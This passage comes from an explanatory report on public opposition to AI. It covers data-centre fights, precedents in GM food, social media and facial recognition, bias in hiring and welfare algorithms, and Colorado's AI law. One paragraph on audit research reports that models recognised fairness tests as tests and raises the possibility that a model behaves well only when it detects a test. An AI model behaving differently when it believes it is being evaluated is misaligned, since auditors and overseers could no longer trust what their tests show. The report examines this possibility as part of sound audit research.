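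Better siting would deal with some of that. Companies have already looked for emptier land, but Levy describes ranchers and farmers there who are short of water and have joined forces with environmental groups they would normally oppose politically. In New Mexico, a water-rights lawyer from a pecan-farming family was running for county office as a Republican while an environmental group challenged Project Jupiter's well permits. A site with plenty of water and no neighbours would be better, but it would also need a good power supply, and there are probably few such sites.

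Local payments might do more to win support for data centres. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, warns that towns which refuse data centres will miss out on tax revenue and payments from technology companies. Some places may come to agree, and Mamo, a critic of the industry, says parts of the country want the development. Voters in Perry, Ohio, didn't ban data centres, but 87% voted to require any very large one that wants a tax break to post a bond first. This suggests that people will consider accepting data centres if the terms protect them.

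Residents may also want to be consulted. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said the feeling that politicians weren't listening had affected their vote, while 23% named the data centres themselves. A company that negotiates a payment to a town in public might win over people who would only get angrier if it agreed the same payment with the council in secret.

If bargains like these became common, opposition to data centres would fall because people had got something they wanted, not because it had become merely symbolic. Opposition could also fall as construction slows, since most of the fights are about data centres that don't exist yet. Ohio already has more than 200 working data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), but most of this year's anger there was about proposed ones. When companies have built as much as they need, or run out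 of money to build more, there will be fewer proposals to put on a ballot.

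## What happened with earlier disliked technologies

Some disliked technologies have been around long enough to offer clues about how people will treat AI once it has been ordinary for twenty years, which polls from 2026 can't show. Genetically modified (GM) food is the closest match for built-in AI, because people eat it as an unseen ingredient in something else. Facial recognition resembles decision systems, because it is used to judge people who never chose to use it. Agents have no good precedent, but social media comes nearest, because people kept giving it their personal information while they distrusted the companies that ran it. This section looks at what happened to opinion, use and the law for each technology.

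### GM food in the United States

American farmers began planting GM varieties of the main field crops in 1996. Most of these plants survive a weedkiller, produce a protein that kills insects, or do both. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, weedkiller-tolerant soya rose from 17% of soya acres in 1997 to 68% in 2001 and 96% in 2025. GM maize spread more slowly, from 25% of maize acres in 2000 to 40% in 2003, but weedkiller-tolerant maize alone now covers about 92%. As a result, most processed food in the country contains at least one GM ingredient, according to Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights*.

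Meanwhile, opinion got worse. In Gallup polls that Blizzard reports in *Genetically Altered Foods*, the share of Americans who saw GM food as a serious health hazard rose from 27% in 1999 to 34% in 2003. Pew Research Center later asked a different question, and the share who thought GM food was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. *About half of U.S. adults are wary of health effects* (Funk, 2020) reports that it was 51% in October 2019. After more than twenty years of eating GM food, Americans had not come to trust it. Those who had heard a lot about it were more likely to think it less healthy (55%) than those who had heard nothing (39%).

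This dislike had no visible effect on planting, probably because farmers, not shoppers, choose the seed. Shoppers' objections affect what farmers plant only if a food company refuses to buy the crop. This happened in 1999, when McCain Foods, the largest processor of frozen potatoes, said it would stop buying GM potatoes because it expected consumers to resist them.

In a YouGov survey, 39% of American adults said they don't buy GM food and 43% said they do. Some of the 39% may avoid it by buying organic, but many must be eating modified maize or soya without knowing. They may think of GM food as whole produce, such as tomatoes, and not as ingredients, such as the syrup in fizzy drinks. "AI vegans", who refuse to use AI, could also end up using it without knowing.

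Other shoppers did change what they bought. Ryan, Henggeler and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*, found that online engagement with articles about GM food peaked around September 2015 and then declined, while the number of new products labelled GMO-free kept growing. Most of them work for Bayer, which sells GM seed, and they attribute the growth to the legacy of an anti-GMO narrative, but the product counts don't depend on that explanation. Companies evidently found enough customers for GMO-free products, while farmers kept planting modified seed on almost every acre of soya.

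### Vermont's label

Most Americans tell pollsters they want labels on GM food, but voters haven't supported labels in ballot initiatives. Polls on AI regulation may also overstate how much support it would get in a vote, although voters did support restrictions on data centres when they had the chance.

In 2014, Vermont's legislature passed a law requiring labels on packaged food produced with genetic engineering, starting on 1 July 2016. A federal law overrode the requirement within weeks of that date, but labelled packets stayed on the shelves for months. Many scientific organisations had opposed mandatory labels, and a common worry was that shoppers would read them as warnings.

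Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) tested this in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* by surveying 7,871 people, 2,755 of them in Vermont. They measured opposition and concern on scales from 1 to 5, where 5 was the highest.

| Survey | Labels in Vermont's shops | Vermont, average opposition | Rest of the U.S., average concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2014 | No | 3.74 | 3.19 |
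| March 2015 | No | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | No | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 | Yes | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | Yes | 3.72 | 3.19 |

In one survey, Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed GM food, and in the other, Americans elsewhere said how worried they were about it as a health hazard. The levels therefore aren't comparable, but the changes roughly are. Average opposition in Vermont fell by 0.24 points after the labels appeared, and concern elsewhere rose by 0.04, a difference of 0.28.

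Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, is larger because it comes from a model that allows for separate trends in the two places. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, and the model assumes it would have kept rising without them. This roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.59 points.

The table gives reason for more caution, because Vermonters were almost exactly as opposed in March 2017 as three years earlier. Much of the measured fall is from the March 2016 peak, and without that survey the simple estimate would be about half as large. The study is good evidence that labels didn't increase opposition, but weaker evidence that they reduced it.

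Sales data show a similar pattern. Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues (2023), in *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, found that Vermont's label had no effect on demand. Sales of non-GMO products had already risen while legislators were debating the law, and they also rose in states that debated labels but never required them. The debate seems to have influenced shoppers more than the label did. It could also explain the March 2016 peak, a few months before the law took effect, although Kolodinsky and Lusk found Vermonters about equally likely to have seen information on the subject before and after the labels appeared.

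In an article by Wallheimer for Purdue University, Lusk suggests instead that opposition fell because people saw the label on brands they already trusted and decided the ingredients must be all right. If so, AI labels might lower people's opinions less in ordinary life than they do in experiments. Those experiments show people a labelled story or song at a time when most of what they read and hear has no label, and the label would no longer make a work stand out if nearly everything had one.

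The federal law took full effect only in 2022, about 26 years after the first large plantings, and companies could comply without drawing much attention. They had to use the less familiar word "bioengineered", but could put the disclosure behind a QR code. They didn't have to disclose highly refined ingredients if the modified genes were no longer detectable. A federal appeals court ruled against both the QR codes and the exemption in October 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026). Campaigners for AI labels could likewise win a law and then spend a decade in court over what it covers.

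### The same crops in Europe

European opponents of GM food won early. As Ryan and colleagues recount, the European Union began a six-year moratorium on new GM approvals in 1998. In March 1999 Marks & Spencer became the first British supermarket to ban GM ingredients, and Sainsbury's, Safeway and Tesco followed. The BSE ("mad cow") crisis had already damaged trust in food safety authorities, much as social media had damaged trust in technology companies before ChatGPT.

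Timing probably helped too, since the supermarkets acted before GM ingredients were in most of what they sold. When Californians voted on mandatory labels in 2012, the great majority of American soya was already modified, and a food company that wanted to avoid modified soya would have had to rebuild its supply chain. AI is closer to the American situation, since companies have already put language models into search engines and office software.

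Fewer Europeans now seem to worry about GM food. In a 2010 survey summarised in Faunalytics' *Special Eurobarometer*, 66% were very or fairly worried about it. Eurobarometer's *Food safety* (2025) found that 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology when asked to say in their own words what concerned them about food. When they could pick up to five from a list of food risks they had heard of, 25% chose GM ingredients. The questions are too different to measure a decline, but GM food is no longer a leading worry.

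The strict rules have mostly stayed anyway. Europe took more than a quarter of a century to loosen rules that date from the height of the anger. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes an exemption, adopted in June, for gene-edited plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Plants with more extensive changes still need a risk assessment, authorisation and labels, and member states can still ban their cultivation. The regulation entered into force in July with a two-year implementation period (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*).

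Among these cases, American GM food is the best support for the forecast that opposition will become symbolic, and European GM food is some of the best evidence against it. The plants were the same, but the two publics differed in how early they objected and how much they trusted their regulators, and the two markets differed in whether a few large buyers were willing to refuse GM products.

### Social media after Cambridge Analytica

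Pew found that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019. The share who thought the effect was negative nearly doubled to 33%.

Facebook's best-known scandal broke in March 2018, when journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to it. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. People urged each other to quit under the hashtag #DeleteFacebook. In a Pew survey a few months later, 26% of American users said they had deleted the app from their phone in the past year, and 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more.

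The backlash against Facebook hardly shows in the share of Americans who use it. Pew found that 68% of American adults used Facebook in January 2018, 69% a year later and 71% in 2025, though it changed its survey method in that time. Use of Instagram, which the same company owns, rose from 35% to 50% between 2018 and 2025. Deleting an app doesn't close the account, and a person who comes back after a month counts as a user again.

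People stay on social media partly because everyone else does. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American students to put a price on leaving TikTok. On average, they wanted $59 to deactivate their accounts while other students kept theirs, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Their position is much like that of the two illustrators who would both prefer a market without AI. Continued use is therefore a poor guide to whether such people would welcome a ban.

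In April 2018, a month after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook stopped funding the campaign against a California ballot measure on consumer privacy. California passed a similar law that June. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, but Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed. An observer in 2020 could reasonably have called most of the backlash symbolic.

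Stricter laws came later and concerned children more than data. Since December 2025, Australia has required the largest platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 its government said platforms had removed about 4.7 million accounts. Britain has required platforms to protect children from harmful content since July 2025. Several US states have passed laws on age checks or parental consent. Courts blocked some of them, but in August 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Mississippi to enforce its law while a challenge continued.

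Distrust of social media was therefore dormant for some years, at least politically, rather than merely performative. It led to legislation once campaigners focused on protecting children, which almost nobody would oppose. But the law had little to do with the original complaint, and a rule about fifteen-year-olds does nothing for an Australian adult whose data Cambridge Analytica took in 2014. If AI follows this course, public distrust could eventually produce strict rules on chatbots for children without changing how AI is used in adults' loan applications.

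### Facial recognition and the people it misidentifies

Facial recognition software compares a photograph with a database of faces and returns the most likely matches. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using it. More than a dozen other cities followed. Portland, Oregon, went furthest in 2020 by also barring private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

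Civil liberties groups drove the campaign for these bans, helped by researchers who had measured higher facial recognition error rates for women and people with darker skin. The public mostly didn't share their opposition. In a Pew survey in late 2021, 46% of Americans said widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society, 27% said it would be bad and 27% weren't sure. The bleak forecast depends on harms in unseen systems going unopposed once public anger fades (step 5), but councils acted on this unseen system when most of the public wasn't angry about it.

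San Francisco also acted before the public knew of any wrongful arrest in the United States caused by a facial recognition match. The first widely known case was that of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters. Software had matched his old driving-licence photograph to a blurry image of a shoplifter. The police held him for about thirty hours. In a settlement four years later, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the country after false matches. The true number could be much higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the software.

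Some governments soon loosened their restrictions on facial recognition. New Orleans banned it in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. In 2021, Virginia prohibited local police from using it without the legislature's approval, which the legislature gave, with conditions, a year later. Both changes came as concern about crime was rising.

Police also found ways around the rules. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that police in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years, although the city's ordinance allowed only searches for particular suspects.

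Use of facial recognition has grown in most other places. London's police scan crowds with live cameras, and American airports compare travellers' faces with their identity documents. 404 Media reported in June 2025 that American immigration officers had an app that could identify someone from a photograph taken on the street. The European Union's AI Act restricts live use by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crime and missing persons.

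Opposition to facial recognition produced laws within a few years and changed how police work in some cities, but the technology spread anyway. The forecast doesn't really allow for this mixed result. Opponents also had an advantage that opponents of other hidden systems lack, because the harm was easier to discover and document. Williams found out about the match because detectives showed him the photograph. A job applicant turned down by software gets only an email, whereas a wrongful arrest leaves a named victim with a lawyer and a court file.

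### Why the cases give no odds, and where AI differs

These three cases shouldn't be tallied for or against the forecast, because the result for GM food depends on the continent and the result for social media depends on whether one looks at 2020 or 2025. The cases were also chosen because they resemble the ways LLMs are moving beyond chat and because the disputes were large enough to produce polls and laws. A technology that people disliked for a year and then accepted would probably have produced neither, so the sample makes lasting opposition look more common than it is. The sample also omits products that public dislike killed before they spread, which biases it in the other direction. We could infer very little about probability even from a fair sample of three.

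These cases show how long opposition can take to have an effect. European supermarkets took about three years to respond, and San Francisco banned facial recognition before any wrongful arrest had become a national story. Australia's law on children's accounts took effect more than seven years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and the American GM label took a quarter of a century. Results came fastest where a single buyer or a city council could refuse the technology.

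The largest difference between AI and all three is its threat to jobs. Few office workers had reason to fear that GM soya or Facebook would replace them. People could dislike these technologies for decades without losing anything they noticed. If AI puts many people out of work, they will remember their objection without a label or a newspaper investigation, and opposition could be much stronger than any of these cases suggests. If it doesn't, the American experience with GM food is a better guide.

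AI also changes unusually fast, though the speed of its adoption is less unusual. Genetically modified soya went from 17% to 68% of American soya acreage in four years, which is comparable to the spread of chatbots. But a modified soya plant today does much the same job as one from 1996, so a label designed in 2016 still made sense in 2022. Language models went from answering questions to running tools and finishing long tasks in about the time it took New Orleans to ban facial recognition, reverse the ban and be found breaking its own rules. If a law responding to the anger of 2026 took as long as Australia's, it would arrive in about 2034 and might well regulate products that nobody uses any more.

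## Algorithmic bias in decisions people do not see

Step 5 of the bleak forecast is that people will not oppose harms in systems they do not see, and algorithmic bias is its main test. The harm from bias is visible in the totals for a group but hardly ever in one person's experience, unlike a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match.

### How bias gets into a decision system

Hiring software can be biased without anyone intending it. Suppose an employer trains software on ten years of CVs, labelled to show who was hired. If managers used to prefer men, the software will learn to give higher scores to CVs that share features with those of the men who were hired. The best-known case, which became public in 2018, is a recruiting tool at Amazon. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) notes that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

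Deleting each applicant's sex from the data doesn't remove the bias, because other details carry some of the same information. A postcode can stand in for race in a segregated city, and a career gap of several years can stand in for motherhood. Software can mark applicants down for such gaps simply because the people hired in the past had fewer of them. Other systems use personal characteristics directly. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) mentions an algorithm at Austria's public employment service that used gender and care duties when sorting unemployed people into three tiers.

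Bias can also come from the choice of what to predict. An employer wants people who will do the job well, but it has no record of how well the people it rejected would have done. The software therefore has to predict something on file, such as who got hired or who received good reviews, and a biased manager may have decided both. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hiring-software company pymetrics used current staff instead. It had applicants play online games, and trained a model for each client to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in pymetrics's database. Such a model selects applicants who resemble those employees, who may or may not be the best people for the work.

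A system can make more mistakes about one group than another, often because the training data contain fewer examples from that group. Suppose a fraud model checks 1,000 native-born and 1,000 immigrant benefit claimants, all of them honest, and flags 50 of the native-born and 100 of the immigrants. An honest immigrant is then twice as likely to be investigated. A city could truthfully report that its model clears 92.5% of honest claimants without revealing this difference.

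### What a language model adds

An LLM can read the free text of a CV, so its assessment can be affected by a first name, a club, a second language or a turn of phrase. It also has associations from its training. An employer that trains its own ranking model can at least examine the past decisions it used, but an employer that rents an LLM depends on text and training methods that the developer chose. *BiasLab* (2026) found that LLMs leaned consistently to one side on contested questions in personnel work, including employment gaps. A model may therefore have a bias about career breaks before it processes any particular mother's CV.

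LLMs produce prose as well as scores, and bias is harder to measure in prose. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns, memberships and a few descriptive phrases, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. Five models wrote a short recommendation for each version. The recommendations for women used more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness than those for men, mostly because the models repeated the phrases planted in the CVs.

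A social worker who gets a half-page summary of a sixty-page case file likewise can't see what the model left out. If its summaries called claimants from one group "evasive" slightly more often than those from other groups, no pass rate would reveal it. The hiring experiment is only indirect evidence here, because case files deal more with debts and illnesses than with skills.

### Sixty women who can't find out

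This kind of harm is easy to measure with data on all the decisions, but nearly impossible for an individual applicant to notice. For example, an employer's software might screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are, as groups, equally well qualified.

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed the screen | 200 | 140 |
| Rejected | 800 | 860 |
| Pass rate | 20% | 14% |

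The women's pass rate divided by the men's is 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. The rule may not last, because the National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, plans to rescind much of the guideline that contains it.

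A low ratio could be due to chance, so analysts also compare the gap with its standard error, the amount such a gap typically varies by chance. Across both groups, 340 of 2,000 people passed, or 17%. The standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.017. The gap of 0.06 is about 3.6 times as large. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap that big would turn up less than once in 2,000 tries.

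At the men's rate, 200 women would have passed, so the bias kept 60 women from passing. Those 60 are only 7% of the 860 women who got the rejection email. Even a rejected woman who saw the whole table should conclude that she would probably have failed anyway, and none of the 60 can tell that she is one of them.

In practice she doesn't have the table, and if she asks around she will find plenty of rejected men. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, warns that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't adequately explain (Burrows (2026), *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). Each of the 60 lost only a chance at an interview, which is not much to take to a lawyer. They also don't know who the others are, so they can't hold a meeting as the neighbours of a proposed data centre can.

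Bias at a small employer can go undetected even when its records are perfect. If 50 men and 50 women apply and 10 men and 7 women pass, the women's pass rate is 0.70 times the men's, but the gap is only 0.8 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

The harm also grows with repetition. Suppose applicants try ten employers whose screens all have these pass rates and work independently. About 11% of the men and 22% of the women will fail all ten. At the men's pass rate, roughly half of those women would have passed at least one screen. This is serious damage, but it is spread over ten companies, and a woman rejected by all ten seems likelier to rewrite her CV than to suspect the software.

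Outsiders may soon have less information about employers' workforces. In *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, Greene (2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to end a 60-year-old requirement that larger employers report their staff numbers by sex and race, though the proposal still needed final approval. Those forms count employees, not applicants, so they wouldn't expose the screen in the example, but they can give someone a reason to ask about it.

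### What happened to real applicants

The best evidence on real applicants comes from pymetrics, which gave Bommasani and colleagues records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Its models, which were not LLMs, scored how applicants played games. Taken together, the results look acceptable. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

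Employers fill one position at a time, and American guidelines apply to each job. When the researchers tested every position with enough data separately, 10.6% of them showed adverse impact against Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black people went to those positions. If these applications had passed at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 would have earned a recommendation. The combined figures, which the company's own researchers had published earlier, did not show this shortfall.

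This happened even though the games didn't ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The true number could be higher, because only about 40% of applicants stated their race. But the study didn't measure whether the games predict good work, and an employer would have a defence if its test did.

Applicants screened repeatedly by the same vendor also did worse than they would have if each decision were independent. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations. The researchers found no such pattern in a large earlier experiment that sent fake CVs to 108 big American companies. Employers that share a vendor can therefore make it more likely that an applicant is rejected for every job they apply for.

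### Audits of language models

The most widely quoted result about LLMs and hiring is already dated. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington had three open-source models match CVs to job descriptions. According to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test*, the models favoured names associated with white people 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time. Black men fared worst, which Wilson and Caliskan also stress in their own summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025). The models measured how closely two texts matched rather than answering questions as a chatbot does.

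Most later audits don't show that pattern. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings, using pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, and asked whether to call each one. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called White candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black ones, slightly above the 1.6-point gap found among human employers. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black candidates. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men, while most newer models favoured women. The largest gender gap, 5.8 points, was nearly as big as the one in the worked example, with the sexes reversed. The contrast between generations rests on a single old model, but the newer models came from eight developers and their results were fairly similar.

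Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps in the same direction, but only in more realistic tests. Instructions to avoid bias seemed to work in simple tests, but when the prompt included a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that models also scored women higher in Japanese-language hiring.

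Other results differ. *FAIRE* (2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B rated Asian and Black CVs lower, although Gao and colleagues found no racial gap in the same model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower salaries for them. Keita and colleagues also asked for salaries, and all five of their mostly older models recommended 1% to 3% more on average for the male version of a CV. Part of that gap came from the descriptive phrases. In a smaller test that held the phrases constant, a man's name and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

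Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report the most careful null result in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the callback rates of Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points. List order had at least as large an effect as race, with the candidate listed first gaining about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four.

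A model might behave well only because it detects a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one CV under four names, and the models ranked all four candidates equal every time. When later asked what the request had been for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore disguised other tests by mixing candidates of different quality, and the models identified these as fairness tests unprompted only 2% of the time. The disguised tests still showed no detectable racial penalty in hiring, so test detection can't fully explain the models' good behaviour. Small penalties remain possible, particularly in lending and medicine, where the disguised tests were less sensitive.

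Together, these audits suggest that current LLMs are unlikely to mark down Black or female applicants heavily just because of their names. They provide much less evidence about bias through postcodes, career gaps and schools, which differ between groups of real applicants but are held constant when only the name changes. A model could pass every name test and still reject far more mothers than fathers because it marks applicants down for career gaps. Detecting this requires records of real applicants like those from pymetrics, which none of these LLM audits had.

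### Whether a human reviewer catches it

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well that protects against bias. The study gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so participants had to choose more people from one group than from the other, and the study measured which group they favored.

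For well-paid jobs, participants who had no advice chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. That figure rose to 75% when recommendations from a simulated AI favoured white candidates about as strongly as the models in the 2024 study had, and to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates. It fell to 9% when the AI recommended only candidates who weren't white. Participants who rated the advice as poor still followed it to a surprising degree, at least when it favoured candidates who weren't white.

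The task made it easy to follow the AI because the four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the software break the tie. Real candidates usually differ more. The participants were also paid volunteers rather than recruiters, although hiring experience made no clear difference to their choices. But close calls are common in hiring, and a manager who checked any one of these shortlists would have found nothing wrong with it.

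The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who defied the stereotype for the job. Caliskan says in the article that she doesn't want to leave all the responsibility to the people who use AI. That seems right, since the participants roughly copied whatever bias the AI showed. If current LLMs have only small biases, human reviewers will pass on small ones, but they are unlikely to stop a large one.

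### Two welfare systems in the Netherlands

Rotterdam used an algorithm to score welfare recipients' risk of fraud. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes how the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the scores. People scored worse if they spoke limited Dutch, a fairly direct proxy for being an immigrant, or if they had seemed shy to a social worker, so one official's impression could affect a claimant's score. Those flagged didn't know they were on a list, or why. They could face an uncomfortable investigation and lose their benefits.

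Unlike the rejected job applicants, these people knew something was happening to them. But a claimant cannot tell from an investigation whether it began with an algorithm, a tip from a neighbour or a random check, and people who depend on a welfare office have good reason not to challenge it.

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fairer system, Smart Check, for picking out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. According to the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points and learned from historical cases, and an employee checked whatever it flagged. The model estimated which applications were likely to need investigation. The need for investigation is easier to find in old files than fraud is, but it depends partly on whom officials had chosen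 to investigate before. The register entry also listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages, based on the city's own bias analysis.

Amsterdam found bias in testing and revised the model. When the city tried the revised model on live applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to a summary by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a weaker source from a consultant's blog, says the model had at first wrongly targeted migrants and men. If so, the correction moved the errors from one group to another. MIT Technology Review reports that the city concluded the system was neither fair nor effective, and that it gave reporters several versions of the model and data from the pilot.

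Claimants could hardly have discovered any of this themselves. Amsterdam found the problem because its officials chose to look for one and were willing to give up a project they had spent a great deal of money on.

### When software is fairer than the people it replaces

The alternative to a biased system is usually a person who is also biased, and on some measures human employers discriminate much more than LLMs do. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, had 29 models choose between candidates for 177 occupations and compared the choices with decades of experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. The LLM figures are for models that had been further trained to be useful as assistants.

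| Equally qualified candidates | Human employers | LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women compared with men | 4% more positive responses | 13% more |
| Black compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

This would be a large improvement for disabled and Black applicants. The comparison is rough, because the people judged applications for real vacancies while the models judged made-up profiles that stated race, sex and disability. A 13% preference for women is also a bias under the definition used here, and a man who loses a place because of it can't tell that bias was the reason.

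Wang and colleagues trace much of the pattern to that later training, which strengthened the preference for women and Black candidates but increased the penalty for disabled candidates. In the one model family whose training data they could inspect, the safety material covered the treatment of disabled people less than that of women or Black people. They also note that human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, so an applicant who faces it at one firm may avoid it at the next. The models' biases, however, were similar across developers. A disabled applicant would probably do better on average with LLMs than with human employers, but would have fewer chances to avoid the remaining penalty.

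Software is also easier to test than a recruiter, who can't judge the same CV a thousand times under different names without remembering it. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics rerun a sample of past applicants through 495 of its models, and found that every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one. LLMs are a little harder to test because the same request can produce different answers, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time an auditor arrives.

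That advantage matters only if the organisation keeps records and lets somebody examine them. Galdón-Clavell's study of Barcelona's public job agency shows how missing records can limit an audit. The agency's staff searched for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and the audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did equally well overall, but in the middle salary band women reached the shortlist at 0.79 times the men's rate. The agency had no record of whom the platform had left out of its search results, and neither the agency nor the auditor could see how the platform matched candidates to vacancies. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

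The favourable case holds under fairly demanding conditions. The employer has to keep rejected applications and know which groups the applicants belong to. It has to test the system on its own vacancies, job by job, with the prompts it uses in practice, and compare the results with those of the recruiters who would otherwise have decided. Someone with no stake in the result should be able to repeat the test. A company can do all this for a modest sum. But a ratio of 0.70 in its files would help a rejected applicant's lawyer, and the hiring-software firm Workday already faces a class action over alleged bias, so some employers may prefer not to calculate the ratio.

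## Whether law and public pressure reach hidden harms

Step 5 of the bleak forecast, taken literally, is already wrong. By late 2026 several governments had passed laws on automated decisions, and more than 15,000 people had joined a lawsuit over hiring software. But these harms may still be under-addressed. A harm is under-addressed if researchers have documented it, the legal remedies are weak or unenforced, and it gets little public attention. Biased hiring software meets the first condition, though the best evidence comes from pymetrics's older models, not current LLMs.

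### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. It would have required organisations to take steps to prevent discrimination by their AI systems (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026 while a lawsuit continued, and in May the governor signed a replacement that deals mainly with notice. The replacement had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

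The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to software used in decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such software, and a prominent notice on its website is enough. If the software materially influenced a rejection, the employer must explain its role to the applicant in plain language within thirty days, and tell her how to find out the product's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. The applicant can correct factual errors in the data, but not a score. She can also ask for a review by a trained person with the power to overrule the software, but the employer must provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

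Under this law, the employer in the earlier example would send letters to all 1,660 people it rejected. The 60 women who lost out because of the bias would get the same letter as everyone else. A reviewer who reread one woman's CV might decide she deserved an interview, but wouldn't discover that women passed at 0.70 times the men's rate. The act doesn't require the employer to calculate that figure.

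Enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) quotes the attorney general's department as planning to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw, who writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complains that this promise isn't binding and asks for another twelve months. A focus on intentional violations is also poorly suited to algorithmic bias, which employers seldom intend.

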